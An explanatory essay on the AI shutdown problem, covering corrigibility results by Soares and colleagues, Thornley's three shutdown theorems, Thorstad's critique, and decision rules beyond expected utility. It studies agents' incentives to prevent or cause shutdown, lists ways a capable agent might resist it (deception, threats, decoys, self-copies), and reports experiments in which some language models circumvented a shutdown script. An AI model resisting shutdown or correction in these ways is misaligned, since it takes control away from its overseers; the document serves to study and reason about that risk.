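# Shutdown theorems and agents that do not maximize expected utility

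## The shutdown button, the three theorems and expected utility

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that shuts down when humans press its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. It is a small, formal part of corrigibility, the area of AI safety concerned with how to build a system that cooperates when its makers want to correct it, even when its goals give it reasons to resist.

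Any two of the three demands are easy to meet. An agent with no goals will shut down on command and never touch the button, and an agent that ignores the button has no reason to interfere with it. But an agent that has goals and will shut down when the button is pressed can usually achieve more by staying on (or, in some cases, by being off), and a capable agent can act on that by preventing or causing the press.

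The standard model of decision-making is an agent that maximizes expected utility. It assigns a utility, which is a number, to each possible outcome, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the products and picks the action with the largest sum. Decision theorists have also developed rival rules, such as giving extra weight to bad outcomes or considering only the worst one. To tell whether an agent that follows one of these rules would leave its shutdown button alone, we need to know exactly which assumptions about an agent imply that it will interfere with the button.

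### Expected utility maximizers and the button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) showed how the difficulty arises for expected utility maximizers. In its model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. The programmers want the agent to follow one utility function in normal operation and to switch after a press to another that rewards shutting down. If they set this reward too low, the agent will accept a loss in its ordinary work to make a press less likely. If they set it too high, the agent will accept a loss to make a press more likely, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm the programmers.

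A reward that exactly matches the value of carrying on removes both incentives, but the match does not last. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has something to lose from a press. A correction term can fix this by continually adjusting the reward so that the agent always expects as much after a press as without one. Soares and colleagues found that this produces odd behavior of its own. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 if there is no press. The correction term gives it the same 10 after a press, which makes the plan worth 10, so the agent builds the arm. Such an agent also won't give up any reward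 to make sure that the machines it builds obey the button too.

Near the end of their paper, they say that a solution may mean abandoning utility maximization altogether, and that it is unclear what could replace it.

### Trajectories, lotteries and the state where the agent can interfere

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems without assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility. Thornley, then a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, derived them from separate conditions on an agent's preferences, so that anyone designing an agent can look for a condition that the agent could violate.

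His framework resembles that of reinforcement learning. At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent chooses an action. A full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and the agent ultimately ranks trajectories. The agent seldom knows which trajectory will follow from an action, so each action amounts to a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over trajectories. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. The agent prefers one action to another exactly when it prefers the lottery it expects from the first to the one it expects from the second, and it never chooses an action when it strictly prefers another available one.

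An agent can lack a preference between two lotteries in two ways. It is indifferent between X and Y if it weakly prefers each to the other, meaning that it finds each at least as good as the other. It has a preferential gap if it weakly prefers neither to the other. A small improvement to one option distinguishes the two cases. Suppose someone has no preference between a job as a teacher and a job as a carpenter. If one more dollar a year for the teaching job makes them prefer it, they were indifferent. If they still have no preference, they had a preferential gap.

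The first theorem concerns what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, in which the agent has three actions. It can Leave the button alone, in which case it thinks the humans will press it with probability g. It can try to Prevent a press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to Cause one, which raises it to h. If the humans press the button, the agent shuts down at once. Otherwise it carries on. The three actions affect only the probabilities of these two outcomes, so interfering takes no time or energy.

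Let P be the lottery that the agent expects after a press and U the lottery that it expects if the button stays unpressed. Prevent then gives the mixture fP + (1 − f)U, which is P with probability f and U with probability 1 − f. Leave gives gP + (1 − g)U, and Cause gives hP + (1 − h)U. Strictly speaking, there are three versions of each lottery, because a trajectory includes the action that led to it. Two of the conditions below, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation and the indifference-shift condition, together make the agent indifferent among the versions of P and among the versions of U, so the simpler notation is harmless.

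An agent that is bound to choose Prevent in such a state is "shutdown-averse", and one that is bound to choose Cause is "shutdown-seeking".

### The four axioms of expected utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent's preferences over lotteries meet four axioms if and only if the agent can be represented as maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) contains a standard version of the axioms and most of the examples that follow.

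Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other, so it has no preferential gaps. A person can usually rank two investment portfolios. It is less obvious that anyone must be able to rank making two more people literate against enabling two more people to live to sixty.

Transitivity means that an agent that weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, also weakly prefers X to Z. A car buyer who judges each pair of cars by whatever feature stands out most can violate it. Such a buyer might prefer car B to car A for its speed, C to B for its safety, and A to C for its looks. The standard objection to such preferences is that a seller could trade the buyer from A to B to C and back to A, collecting a small fee along the way.

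An agent satisfies continuity if, whenever it finds lottery X at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, it finds some mixture of X and Z exactly as good as Y. Small changes in probability therefore never make its preferences jump, and no outcome is infinitely more important to it than another. People who cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill accept a tiny chance of death for ten dollars, though many of them believe they break this axiom because they would never accept such a trade.

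Under Independence, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes the preference between them. Suppose a diner prefers apple pie to cheesecake, and there is a one-in-three chance that the kitchen has already closed. The diner should still order the pie, because the risk of getting no dessert is the same with either order.

### The Allais choices

Independence looks harmless in the restaurant. The French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in 1953 in which many people break it and see nothing wrong with doing so. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prizes run to millions of dollars. The structure is easiest to see if the prizes depend on a draw from a hundred numbered tickets:

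| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: the safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice: the gamble | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice: the smaller prize | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice: the larger prize | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. But within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options. Independence implies that those tickets should make no difference, and the two choices are identical once they are removed.

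No one who maximizes expected utility can have both preferences. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. If such a person prefers the certain million, then u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.1u(5) + 0.89u(1), which simplifies to 0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.1u(5). If they also prefer the larger prize in the second choice, then 0.9u(0) + 0.1u(5) > 0.89u(0) + 0.11u(1), which simplifies to 0.01u(0) + 0.1u(5) > 0.11u(1), the reverse of the first inequality.

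People give fairly sensible reasons for these choices. In the first choice, a person who draws ticket 1 gets nothing when they could have had a million. In the second, getting nothing is the likely result either way, and a chance at five million is worth one more percentage point of risk. How bad it is to get nothing seems to depend on what else could have happened, and Independence rules out such dependence.

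Some theorists keep the axiom and describe the outcomes more finely. If ticket 1 in the gamble yields "nothing, and regret", that outcome differs from plain nothing, and the contradiction goes away. The worry is that enough redescription can make almost any pattern of choice consistent, so the axioms rule out almost nothing.

Other theorists drop Independence, partly because of the Allais choices and partly because of how expected utility theory handles caution. Take two people who would both rather have one cup of coffee than a coin flip between no cups and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other enjoys each cup as much as the last but wants to be sure of getting at least one. Intuitively they value coffee very differently, but expected utility theory implies that both get less out of the second cup than the first, because it has no other way to represent aversion to risk.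 The economist Matthew Rabin derived a stranger consequence in 2000. An expected utility maximizer who, at every level of wealth, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

Philosophers still disagree about whether it is rational to violate Independence, but the answer matters less for designing artificial agents than for people's own choices. Thornley places the shutdown problem in what he calls constructive decision theory, the study of how we want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that do. An engineer could use a rule that philosophers consider irrational, as long as the agent does useful work and doesn't interfere with its shutdown button.

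### What each theorem assumes and concludes

The First Theorem connects what the agent prefers with what it does at the button. It has six conditions.

- Option Set Independence: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y when choosing from one set of options, it weakly prefers X to Y whatever else is on offer.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts which lottery it would choose, or get without choosing, at the next step after each action and each resulting state, and uses these predictions to work out which lottery each of its present actions gives.
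- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in the actions it chose in shutdown-influencing states. It may care a great deal whether the humans press the button. It just does not care, for its own sake, whether it tried to interfere.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, or the indifference-shift condition for short: moving probability between parts of a lottery that the agent finds equally good leaves it indifferent. If it is indifferent between X and Y, for example, it is also indifferent between 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z and 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z.
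- Transitivity, as above.
- Better Chances: take two mixtures of the same lotteries X and Y, one with a larger share p of X and the other with a smaller share q. The agent prefers pX + (1 − p)Y to qX + (1 − q)Y if and only if it prefers X to Y, and this holds for every choice of X, Y, p and q.

It follows that in a shutdown-influencing state, such an agent reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers U to P and Cause if it prefers P to U.

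The six conditions do not include completeness, so an agent with preferential gaps can still meet all of them. But the First Theorem's conclusion does not apply when the agent has no preference between U and P, whether through indifference or through a gap. The theorem would therefore rarely apply to an agent that nearly always lacked such a preference.

The Second Theorem casts doubt on that hope. It applies to agents that satisfy Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. If such an agent lacks a preference between X and Y, then anything it prefers to one it also prefers to the other, and anything it likes less than one it also likes less than the other.

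Thornley illustrates this with an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its run can be short or long, and in either case it can discover anything from 0 to 5 facts, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. Suppose it has no preference between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2. It then prefers a long run with 3 facts to that short run, and a short run with 4 facts to that long run. Each short run can therefore match at most one long run, so the agent lacks a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs and has one in the other 30 or more. Pressing the button turns a long run into a short one, so an agent that discriminates enough to be useful will often care whether the button is pressed.

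The Third Theorem deals with cases where the agent must give up some achievement of its goals to interfere with the shutdown button. It again requires Option Set Independence, Completeness and Transitivity, and adds a new condition, Pareto Indifference. This condition assumes that a number can represent how far the agent achieves its goals at each timestep. It requires the agent to be indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same numbers at every timestep and the same time of shutdown. One can therefore write a trajectory as a list such as ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, for an agent that achieves 6 at the first timestep and 2 at the second, and shuts down at the third.

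The theorem applies wherever the agent is patient. Take a trajectory ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩, where i and j are the agent's achievements at an earlier and a later step and a, b and c are the stretches before, between and after. The agent is patient there if, for some sacrifice e greater than zero and some exchange rates k and l, it has two preferences:

1. It prefers ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ to ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩, so it would give up e early for ke later.
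2. It prefers ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩ to ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩, so it would not take an extra e early at the price of le later.

In every such case, the agent therefore either accepts an early loss to avoid a later shutdown or gives up an early gain to cause the shutdown. Accepting the loss means preferring ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ to ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩, and giving up the gain means preferring ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩ to ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩.

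If the fact-finding agent is reasonably patient, it would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If a step without discoveries adds no value before a shutdown, the agent would also give up those 50 facts to delay shutdown by one step and discover the 101. The more patient the agent, the larger the sacrifice it will make, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

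Thornley concludes that to be sure an agent will not try to manipulate its shutdown button, we must be sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. The theorems do not list Continuity or Independence as conditions, but they do list Better Chances, which is a condition on mixtures and brings in more of expected utility theory than its wording suggests. Giving up Continuity and Independence may therefore help more than it first appears to.

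### A running example

A small example with made-up numbers is enough to compare the decision rules. If the button is pressed, the agent shuts down, which is worth 1 to it, so P is 1 for certain. If the button stays unpressed, the agent continues a risky project, so U is an even gamble between 5 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. The humans will press the button with probability 0.4 if the agent chooses Prevent, 0.6 if it chooses Leave and 0.9 if it chooses Cause.

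For an expected utility maximizer, the gamble U is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5. If the probability of a button press is p, an action is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 2.5 = 2.5 − 1.5p.

| Action | Chance of 1 (shutdown) | Chance of 5 | Chance of 0 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Leave | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.15 |

The agent chooses Prevent, as the First Theorem predicts for an agent that prefers U to P. The value falls in a straight line as the press probability p rises, so the agent will always take the lowest p on offer. If the value of shutdown were raised from 1 to 2.5, the line would be flat and the agent would be indifferent between the actions. Above 2.5, the line would slope upward and the agent would choose Cause. Soares and colleagues found this narrow balance.

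A version of their result about sacrificing value holds here too. Suppose choosing Prevent uses up resources, lowering the value of staying on by some amount x. Prevent is then worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (2.5 − x), or 1.9 − 0.6x, which is more than the 1.6 from Leave as long as x is below 0.5. The agent would sacrifice up to a fifth of the expected value of its project to make a press less likely.

What makes the example useful for other agents is the spread in U. On average, staying on is much better than shutting down. But half the time it turns out worse, and an agent that pays special attention to that half may rank P above U, or may rank the three actions in an order that does not simply follow its ranking of U and P. The rules to compare are these:

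- Risk-weighted agents apply a risk function to the probability of getting at least a given value, so that gains which depend on good luck can count for less than their probability.
- Rank-dependent agents, the wider family to which risk-weighted agents belong, let the weight of an outcome depend on its place in the order from worst to best as well as on its probability.
- Weighted-utility agents give each kind of outcome a weight of its own, whatever its rank, and take a weighted average.
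- Lexicographic agents have several values in strict order of importance and turn to a lower one only to break a tie in those above it.
- Worst-case agents choose the action whose worst possible outcome is best (the maximin rule) or, if they are unsure of the probabilities, the action with the highest minimum expected utility across all the probabilities that they consider possible.
- Regret-based agents compare what an action brings with what another action would have brought in the same circumstances, and try to keep the shortfall small.

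Some of these rules overlap. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, describes maximin as an extreme form of rank-dependent weighting, in which the worst outcome gets all the weight.

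## The case that the theorems reach beyond expected utility

Thornley claims that his theorems cover a wider class of agents than the 2015 results of Soares and colleagues, and that they link incentives more tightly to behavior. The earlier results concern an agent's incentives to interfere with its shutdown button, whereas the First Theorem gives conditions under which an agent will act on those incentives. According to his *MLAB Talk on the Shutdown Problem*, which presents the same work, agents that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility also have these incentives, as long as their preferences meet some innocuous-seeming conditions.

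An agent of this wider kind is easy to construct. Suppose an agent scores outcomes on two scales, facts discovered and users helped, with no exchange rate between them. It prefers one lottery to another exactly when the expected score is higher on at least one scale and no lower on the other. It has a preferential gap whenever one lottery brings more facts and the other helps more users, so it does not maximize the expected value of any single utility function. Now suppose staying on has the higher expected score on both scales. Lowering the chance of a press from 0.6 to 0.4 moves 0.2 of the probability from shutdown to staying on, which raises both expected scores. The agent therefore prefers Prevent to Leave, as an expected utility maximizer would.

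### From a preference to an action

The idea behind the First Theorem is that Prevent shifts probability from P, the lottery after a press, to U, the lottery without one, so an agent that prefers U should prefer Prevent. The full proof is longer because each lottery has a version for each of the three actions: P(Prevent), P(Leave) and P(Cause), and likewise for U.

By Backward Induction, the agent regards Prevent as giving fP(Prevent) + (1 − f)U(Prevent). Leave and Cause work the same way, with g and h in place of f.

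The next step shows that the agent is indifferent among the three versions of P. Each trajectory that could follow a press after the agent chose Prevent has a twin that is identical except that the agent chose Leave. By Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, the agent finds the two equally good. P may be a lottery over many trajectories, but we can turn P(Prevent) into P(Leave) by moving the probability of each trajectory onto its twin, and the indifference-shift condition implies that the agent is indifferent between the resulting lotteries. The same argument works for the three versions of U.

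It also makes the agent indifferent between Prevent and an imaginary lottery, fP(Leave) + (1 − f)U(Leave), which has the same probability of a button press as Prevent but the trajectories of Leave.

Suppose the agent prefers U(Prevent) to P(Prevent). Transitivity extends this preference to the other pairs. Thornley uses a result from the economist Amartya Sen: an agent that prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z must prefer X to Z. (Transitivity implies that it weakly prefers X to Z. If it also weakly preferred Z to X, it would weakly prefer Y to X, because it weakly prefers Y to Z. That would contradict its preference for X over Y.) The same holds if the indifference comes before the preference. So the agent prefers U(Prevent) to P(Leave), because it is indifferent between P(Prevent) and P(Leave). It therefore also prefers U(Leave) to P(Leave), because it is indifferent between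 U(Leave) and U(Prevent). Indifference in one pair extends to the others in the same way. So does a preferential gap, because a preference or indifference in any other pair would extend to the pair with the gap.

Because the agent prefers U(Leave) to P(Leave) and f is lower than g, Better Chances implies that it prefers the imaginary lottery to gP(Leave) + (1 − g)U(Leave), which is what Leave gives. The agent is indifferent between the imaginary lottery and Prevent, so it prefers Prevent to Leave. A parallel argument with the trajectories of Cause shows that it also prefers Prevent to Cause. Since the agent never chooses an action when it strictly prefers another, it chooses Prevent. If it prefers P to U instead, the same steps lead to Cause.

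The argument relies throughout on Option Set Independence, the assumption that the agent's ranking of two lotteries stays the same whatever else is on offer. The chain of comparisons only makes sense under this assumption because the imaginary lottery is not one of the agent's three options.

Thornley goes through the conditions and finds none that engineers would obviously benefit from dropping. An agent that violated Backward Induction would not think even one step ahead, and it is hard to see how it could be useful. Engineers could perhaps train a useful agent to violate Transitivity or the indifference-shift condition, but he doesn't see how that would stop it from interfering with the shutdown button. He calls Better Chances "a precondition for minimally sensible action under uncertainty".

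The case for that last verdict is strong when X and Y are plain outcomes. Suppose an agent prefers finding a cure for a disease to finding nothing, but does not prefer a 90 percent chance of a cure to a 10 percent chance. It would have no reason to choose the experiment more likely to find the cure, so nobody would want to use it. The condition is more demanding when X and Y are lotteries. It implies that a mixture of two lotteries never ranks above the better one or below the worse one.

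The First Theorem needs the strict version of the condition. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) restates it in a weaker form: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y, it weakly prefers the mixture with more X. An agent could meet this weaker version, prefer U to P, and still be indifferent between Prevent and Leave.

### Why a useful agent will seldom lack a preference

An agent that lacked a preference between U and P would escape the First Theorem. The proof of the Second Theorem shows why it is hard for an agent with complete preferences to lack a preference between many pairs of options. Suppose the agent lacks a preference between X and Y. Completeness rules out a preferential gap, so the agent must be indifferent. By the consequence of Transitivity above, if it prefers something to X, it must also prefer it to Y, and if it likes something less than X, it must also like it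 less than Y. The same is true with X and Y swapped, which completes the proof.

The *MLAB Talk on the Shutdown Problem* applies this to three trajectories: a short one, in which humans press the button early, and two long ones, one of which the agent prefers to the other. The agent can't be indifferent between the short trajectory and both long ones. If it is indifferent between the short trajectory and the worse long one, it prefers the better long one to the short one, and has a reason to prevent a press. If it is indifferent between the short trajectory and the better long one, it prefers the short one to the worse long one, and has a reason to cause a press.

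The same argument applies to the fact-finding agent's 36 pairs of short and long runs, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. An agent that counts facts and ignores the length of the run reaches this limit. It is indifferent in the 6 pairs with equal numbers of facts, prefers the long run in 15 and prefers the short run in the other 15. Such an agent does not care about shutdown itself, but it would still often have a reason to influence the button. The share of pairs in which an agent can lack a preference shrinks as it draws finer distinctions. If a run could produce anything from 0 to 100 facts, there would be 10,201 pairs, and the agent could lack a preference in at most 101 of them, or about 1 percent.

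Thornley calls his example "unduly precise". A useful agent only has to generally prefer more facts, so it doesn't need such a neat ranking. But an agent with many preferences among runs of the same length will still have many among runs of different lengths.

He would most like to give up the completeness condition. If the agent had a preferential gap between every short run and every long run, it could lack a preference in all 36 pairs and still prefer more facts to fewer within each length. Thorstad objects that such an agent would forgo rewards. He discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds and to be neutral about how long a run lasts. In his example, the agent can press a button that extends the run from two steps to five and puts another coin within reach. An ordinary agent learns to press it, but a neutral agent picks a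 length at random, however many coins the longer run would bring.

That trade has little to do with risk. An agent could have such gaps and still follow the expected utility rule when comparing options of the same length. The usual risk-weighted, weighted-utility and worst-case rules give every lottery a number, so they make every pair of lotteries comparable and allow no gaps.

### Sacrificing early achievements

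Interfering with a shutdown button usually uses resources. An agent that spends a minute blocking the button, for example, has a minute less for its work. Thornley gives his Third Theorem as a reason to doubt that such losses are enough to make the agent leave the button alone.

Small numbers make the proof easier to follow. Suppose an agent would achieve 10 at each of two timesteps, or ⟨10, 10⟩. It is patient enough to prefer ⟨6, 16⟩ to ⟨10, 10⟩, so it would give up 4 now for 6 later. It also prefers ⟨10, 10⟩ to ⟨14, 4⟩, so it would not take 4 more now at the price of 6 later. If humans press the button after the first step, the agent gets ⟨10, shutdown⟩. By Completeness, there are three cases:

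1. The agent prefers ⟨10, 10⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩. It likes ⟨6, 16⟩ even better, so by Transitivity it prefers ⟨6, 16⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩. It would give up 4 at the first step in order to avoid shutdown at the second.
2. The agent prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨10, 10⟩. It likes ⟨14, 4⟩ even less, so it prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨14, 4⟩. It would pass up an extra 4 at the first step in order to shut down at the second.
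3. The agent is indifferent between ⟨10, 10⟩ and ⟨10, shutdown⟩. Both of the preferences just derived then follow, and the agent would make either sacrifice.

The general proof follows the same steps. Let T be the trajectory ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩ and S the trajectory ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩. Let T⁺ be ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ and T⁻ be ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩, so that a patient agent prefers T⁺ to T and T to T⁻. If the agent weakly prefers T to S, it must prefer T⁺ to S, and if it weakly prefers S to T, it must prefer S to T⁻. Completeness guarantees at least one of these weak preferences, and Option Set Independence again ensures that the rankings don't change with the set of available options.

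The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now for a given later gain. If the later gain is 6, an agent that needs 1.5 later for each 1 it gives up now will sacrifice up to 4, one that needs 1.2 will sacrifice up to 5, and one that needs barely more than 1 will sacrifice almost 6.

The theorem is a little weaker than it may sound, because the agent gains more from its sacrifice than continued operation. In the third case, the agent finds ⟨10, 10⟩ exactly as good as ⟨10, shutdown⟩, so it would give up nothing just to keep its second step as it was. It makes the sacrifice because the second step now brings 16. The proof shows that a patient agent will give up early achievements if the later ones that shutdown would cancel are valuable enough. That condition is probably easy to meet for a capable agent with a long project ahead of it.

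Designers could also make the agent impatient, for instance by training it with rewards that shrink over time. Thornley finds this promising but thinks that every degree of impatience makes the agent either less useful or less safe. A completely impatient agent would consider only the next timestep, and since each action takes one timestep, it would appear to flail about wildly. A more patient agent will give something up to manipulate the button, so its designers would have to make sure that manipulating the button always requires giving up more than the agent would accept.

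### Where attitudes to risk come in

The facts example and the Third Theorem compare trajectories that the agent would get for certain, without involving probabilities. How the agent would handle probabilities therefore makes no difference, even if it has an unusual attitude to risk.

One can check this rule by rule. A risk-weighted agent adjusts the probability of getting at least a given value, but it leaves a probability of 1 unchanged, so it values a trajectory that is certain to occur at its plain utility. A weighted-utility agent multiplies that trajectory's utility by a weight and then divides by the same weight, which leaves the utility unchanged. A maximin agent judges the trajectory by its worst outcome, which is its only outcome. An agent that considers several probability distributions gets the same expected utility for the trajectory from all of them. A lexicographic agent may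 not have a single number for a trajectory, but it can still rank any two trajectories, and its ranking contains no cycles. If any of these agents prefers more facts to fewer, it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. If it is patient, it will make the sacrifices that the Third Theorem describes.

The theorems can apply to regret-based agents even though these agents violate Option Set Independence, since the other available options can change how they rank two lotteries. For example, an agent might try to minimize its largest possible shortfall from the best available result. If its options include two certain trajectories worth 4 and 3, the one worth 3 always falls short by exactly 1 more, so the agent ranks the one worth 4 higher whatever the other options are. The conditions therefore hold among the trajectories that the proofs compare, which is all the proofs require.

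So any agent with a complete, transitive and stable ranking of trajectories that are certain to occur faces the problem these two results describe, however it treats risk. In some situations, that ranking alone determines what the agent does. Suppose a technician is sure to press the button unless the agent stops them, and the agent is sure it can stop them and knows exactly what would follow either way. The agent is then choosing between two trajectories without any risk, so if it prefers the longer one, it will stop the technician no matter how it weighs risks.

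A shutdown-influencing state always involves uncertainty. The press probability g under Leave lies strictly between f and h, so it can be neither 0 nor 1. Leave is therefore a gamble, and the agent needs a rule for gambles to compare it with any other action. Suppose the fact-finding agent prefers a long run with 3 facts to a short run with 3 facts, and faces the press probabilities of the running example, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. An expected utility maximizer with this preference chooses Prevent. A maximin agent can have the same preference between the two runs, but it is indifferent among the three actions because the worst outcome of each is the short run.

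Risk can matter even earlier, when the agent compares U with P. In the running example, an expected utility maximizer prefers to stay on, but a maximin agent considers only the worst possible outcome, 0, and prefers to shut down. Both agents rank the certain outcomes 0, 1 and 5 in the same order. Deriving an action at the button from that order requires something like Better Chances, and whether an agent satisfies it depends on its decision rule.

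### What a shutdown request changes

Thorstad criticizes the First Theorem on different grounds. He notes that some philosophers reject Transitivity, Independence, Backward Induction or stable rankings, but he does not challenge these principles himself. Because he is interested in arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, he asks whether it is hard to build a competent agent that shuts down on request when its actions would lead to one, and that does not try to prevent the request. He drops the requirement that the agent never cause its shutdown button to be pressed, because an agent heading for a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to turn it off.

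Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks something up on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but once its owner asks it to drop the thing, it prefers to drop it. Similarly, an agent might prefer to stay on in general but prefer to shut down once someone asks it to. The First Theorem's setting does not include such a request. Thorstad adds an earlier step, in which a human may send the agent a shutdown request before the agent decides what to do about the button.

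The request changes the agent's beliefs because it is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, especially if the humans can also express how worried they are. In the running example, suppose the request makes the agent believe that staying on carries a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe worth −20. For an expected utility maximizer, U falls from 2.5 to 0.9 × 2.5 − 0.1 × 20 = 0.25, well below the 1 from shutting down. If the agent puts the chance at only 5 percent, U is still 1.375, and the agent continues to resist.

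This reply does not refute the First Theorem. An agent that comes to prefer P to U will choose Cause, as the theorem predicts. The request has changed the preference to which the theorem applies, and Thorstad accepts the outcome because he no longer counts causing a press as a failure.

His other point is an objection to one of the conditions, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. After a request, choosing Prevent defies a human's wishes, while choosing Leave or Cause in an otherwise identical trajectory does not. An agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to find the two trajectories equally good. If it doesn't, it violates the condition, and the proof fails at the step that treats the versions of P as interchangeable.

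Thornley argues against relying on training to make an agent averse to manipulating its shutdown button. Suppose we put the agent in an environment where it can block a human's access to the button, and reward it less when it does. After enough training, it reliably lets the human through. But a capable agent has many other ways to keep humans from pressing the button. It could hide behavior that they would object to, dissuade them with misleading arguments, make threats or promises, get other agents to block the button, build a decoy, or create copies of itself that ignore the button. We could train against each of these and still not know whether the agent had learned a general aversion or only a list of forbidden methods. A list is a real possibility because no simple formula defines manipulation, and a patient agent may be willing to give up a good deal to find a method that isn't on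 it.

The aversion could also be too weak. In the running example, Prevent is worth 0.3 more than Leave to an expected utility maximizer, so an aversion that subtracts 0.5 from the value of any manipulation is enough to make it choose Leave. If the agent finds a project after training that could yield 50 instead of 5, staying on is worth 25, Prevent 15.4 and Leave 10.6. Prevent is then worth 4.8 more than Leave, and an aversion of 0.5 is too small to change the agent's choice.

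Thorstad answers that we need to train this aversion only if agents are otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and to resist requests to stop. He grants that it may be hard to create agents that always do what we want. But he argues that an agent that sometimes fails to do what we want is very different from one that cares so little about human preferences that it would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

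The experiments he reviews are consistent with both views. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once they told the models how to comply. Clear requests made a large difference, as Thorstad would expect. But Grok 4 mostly ignored an instruction that worked on o3 and GPT-5, and none of the tasks involved a catastrophe or other serious harm.

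Thornley and Thorstad are largely applying different standards. Thornley wants to be sure that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone. Probable respect for human wishes is not enough for that, because the respect could be too narrow or too weak for the same reasons that a trained aversion could be. Thorstad asks whether anyone has shown that safe shutdown is hard to achieve, and he is right that the First Theorem alone does not show it.

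Neither argument depends on how the agent handles risk. A cautious agent might prefer shutdown at a smaller chance of catastrophe than an expected utility maximizer would, but it still has to believe the warning and count the catastrophe as bad. An agent that judges each option by its worst outcome could learn a list of forbidden methods instead of a general aversion just as easily as an expected utility maximizer could.

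## The case that the First Theorem assumes most of expected utility theory

Two of the First Theorem's conditions, Better Chances and the indifference-shift condition, concern mixtures of lotteries. For an agent with complete and transitive preferences, Better Chances is equivalent to a well-known weakening of Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory, and the indifference-shift condition, read literally, comes close to Independence itself. If such an agent meets both conditions, it must maximize expected utility unless it violates Continuity, so the theorem would cover few agents that treat risk in unusual ways. This objection is correct about the conditions as Thornley words them, but his proof uses much weaker ones.

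### Better Chances is betweenness

An agent satisfies betweenness if a mixture of two lotteries always ranks between them. Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, credits the condition to the economist Chew Soo Hong and states it in two parts. For any share a strictly between 0 and 1:

- If the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers X to the mixture aX + (1 − a)Y, and prefers the mixture to Y.
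- If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it finds the mixture exactly as good as either.

Thornley does not mention betweenness, but the two conditions are equivalent when preferences are complete and transitive, and the proof is only a few lines long.

Suppose an agent satisfies Better Chances, and let M be the mixture aX + (1 − a)Y. If the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers X to M and M to Y, because the share of X is 1 in X, a in M and 0 in Y. Now suppose it is indifferent between X and Y but not between X and M. By Completeness, it prefers either X to M or M to X. If it prefers X to M, it prefers the option with more X, so by Better Chances, which holds in both directions, it prefers X to Y. If it prefers M to X, it prefers the option with more Y, so it prefers Y to X. Both conclusions contradict its indifference between X and Y. An agent that is indifferent between X and Y must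 therefore be indifferent between X and M, and by Transitivity between M and Y.

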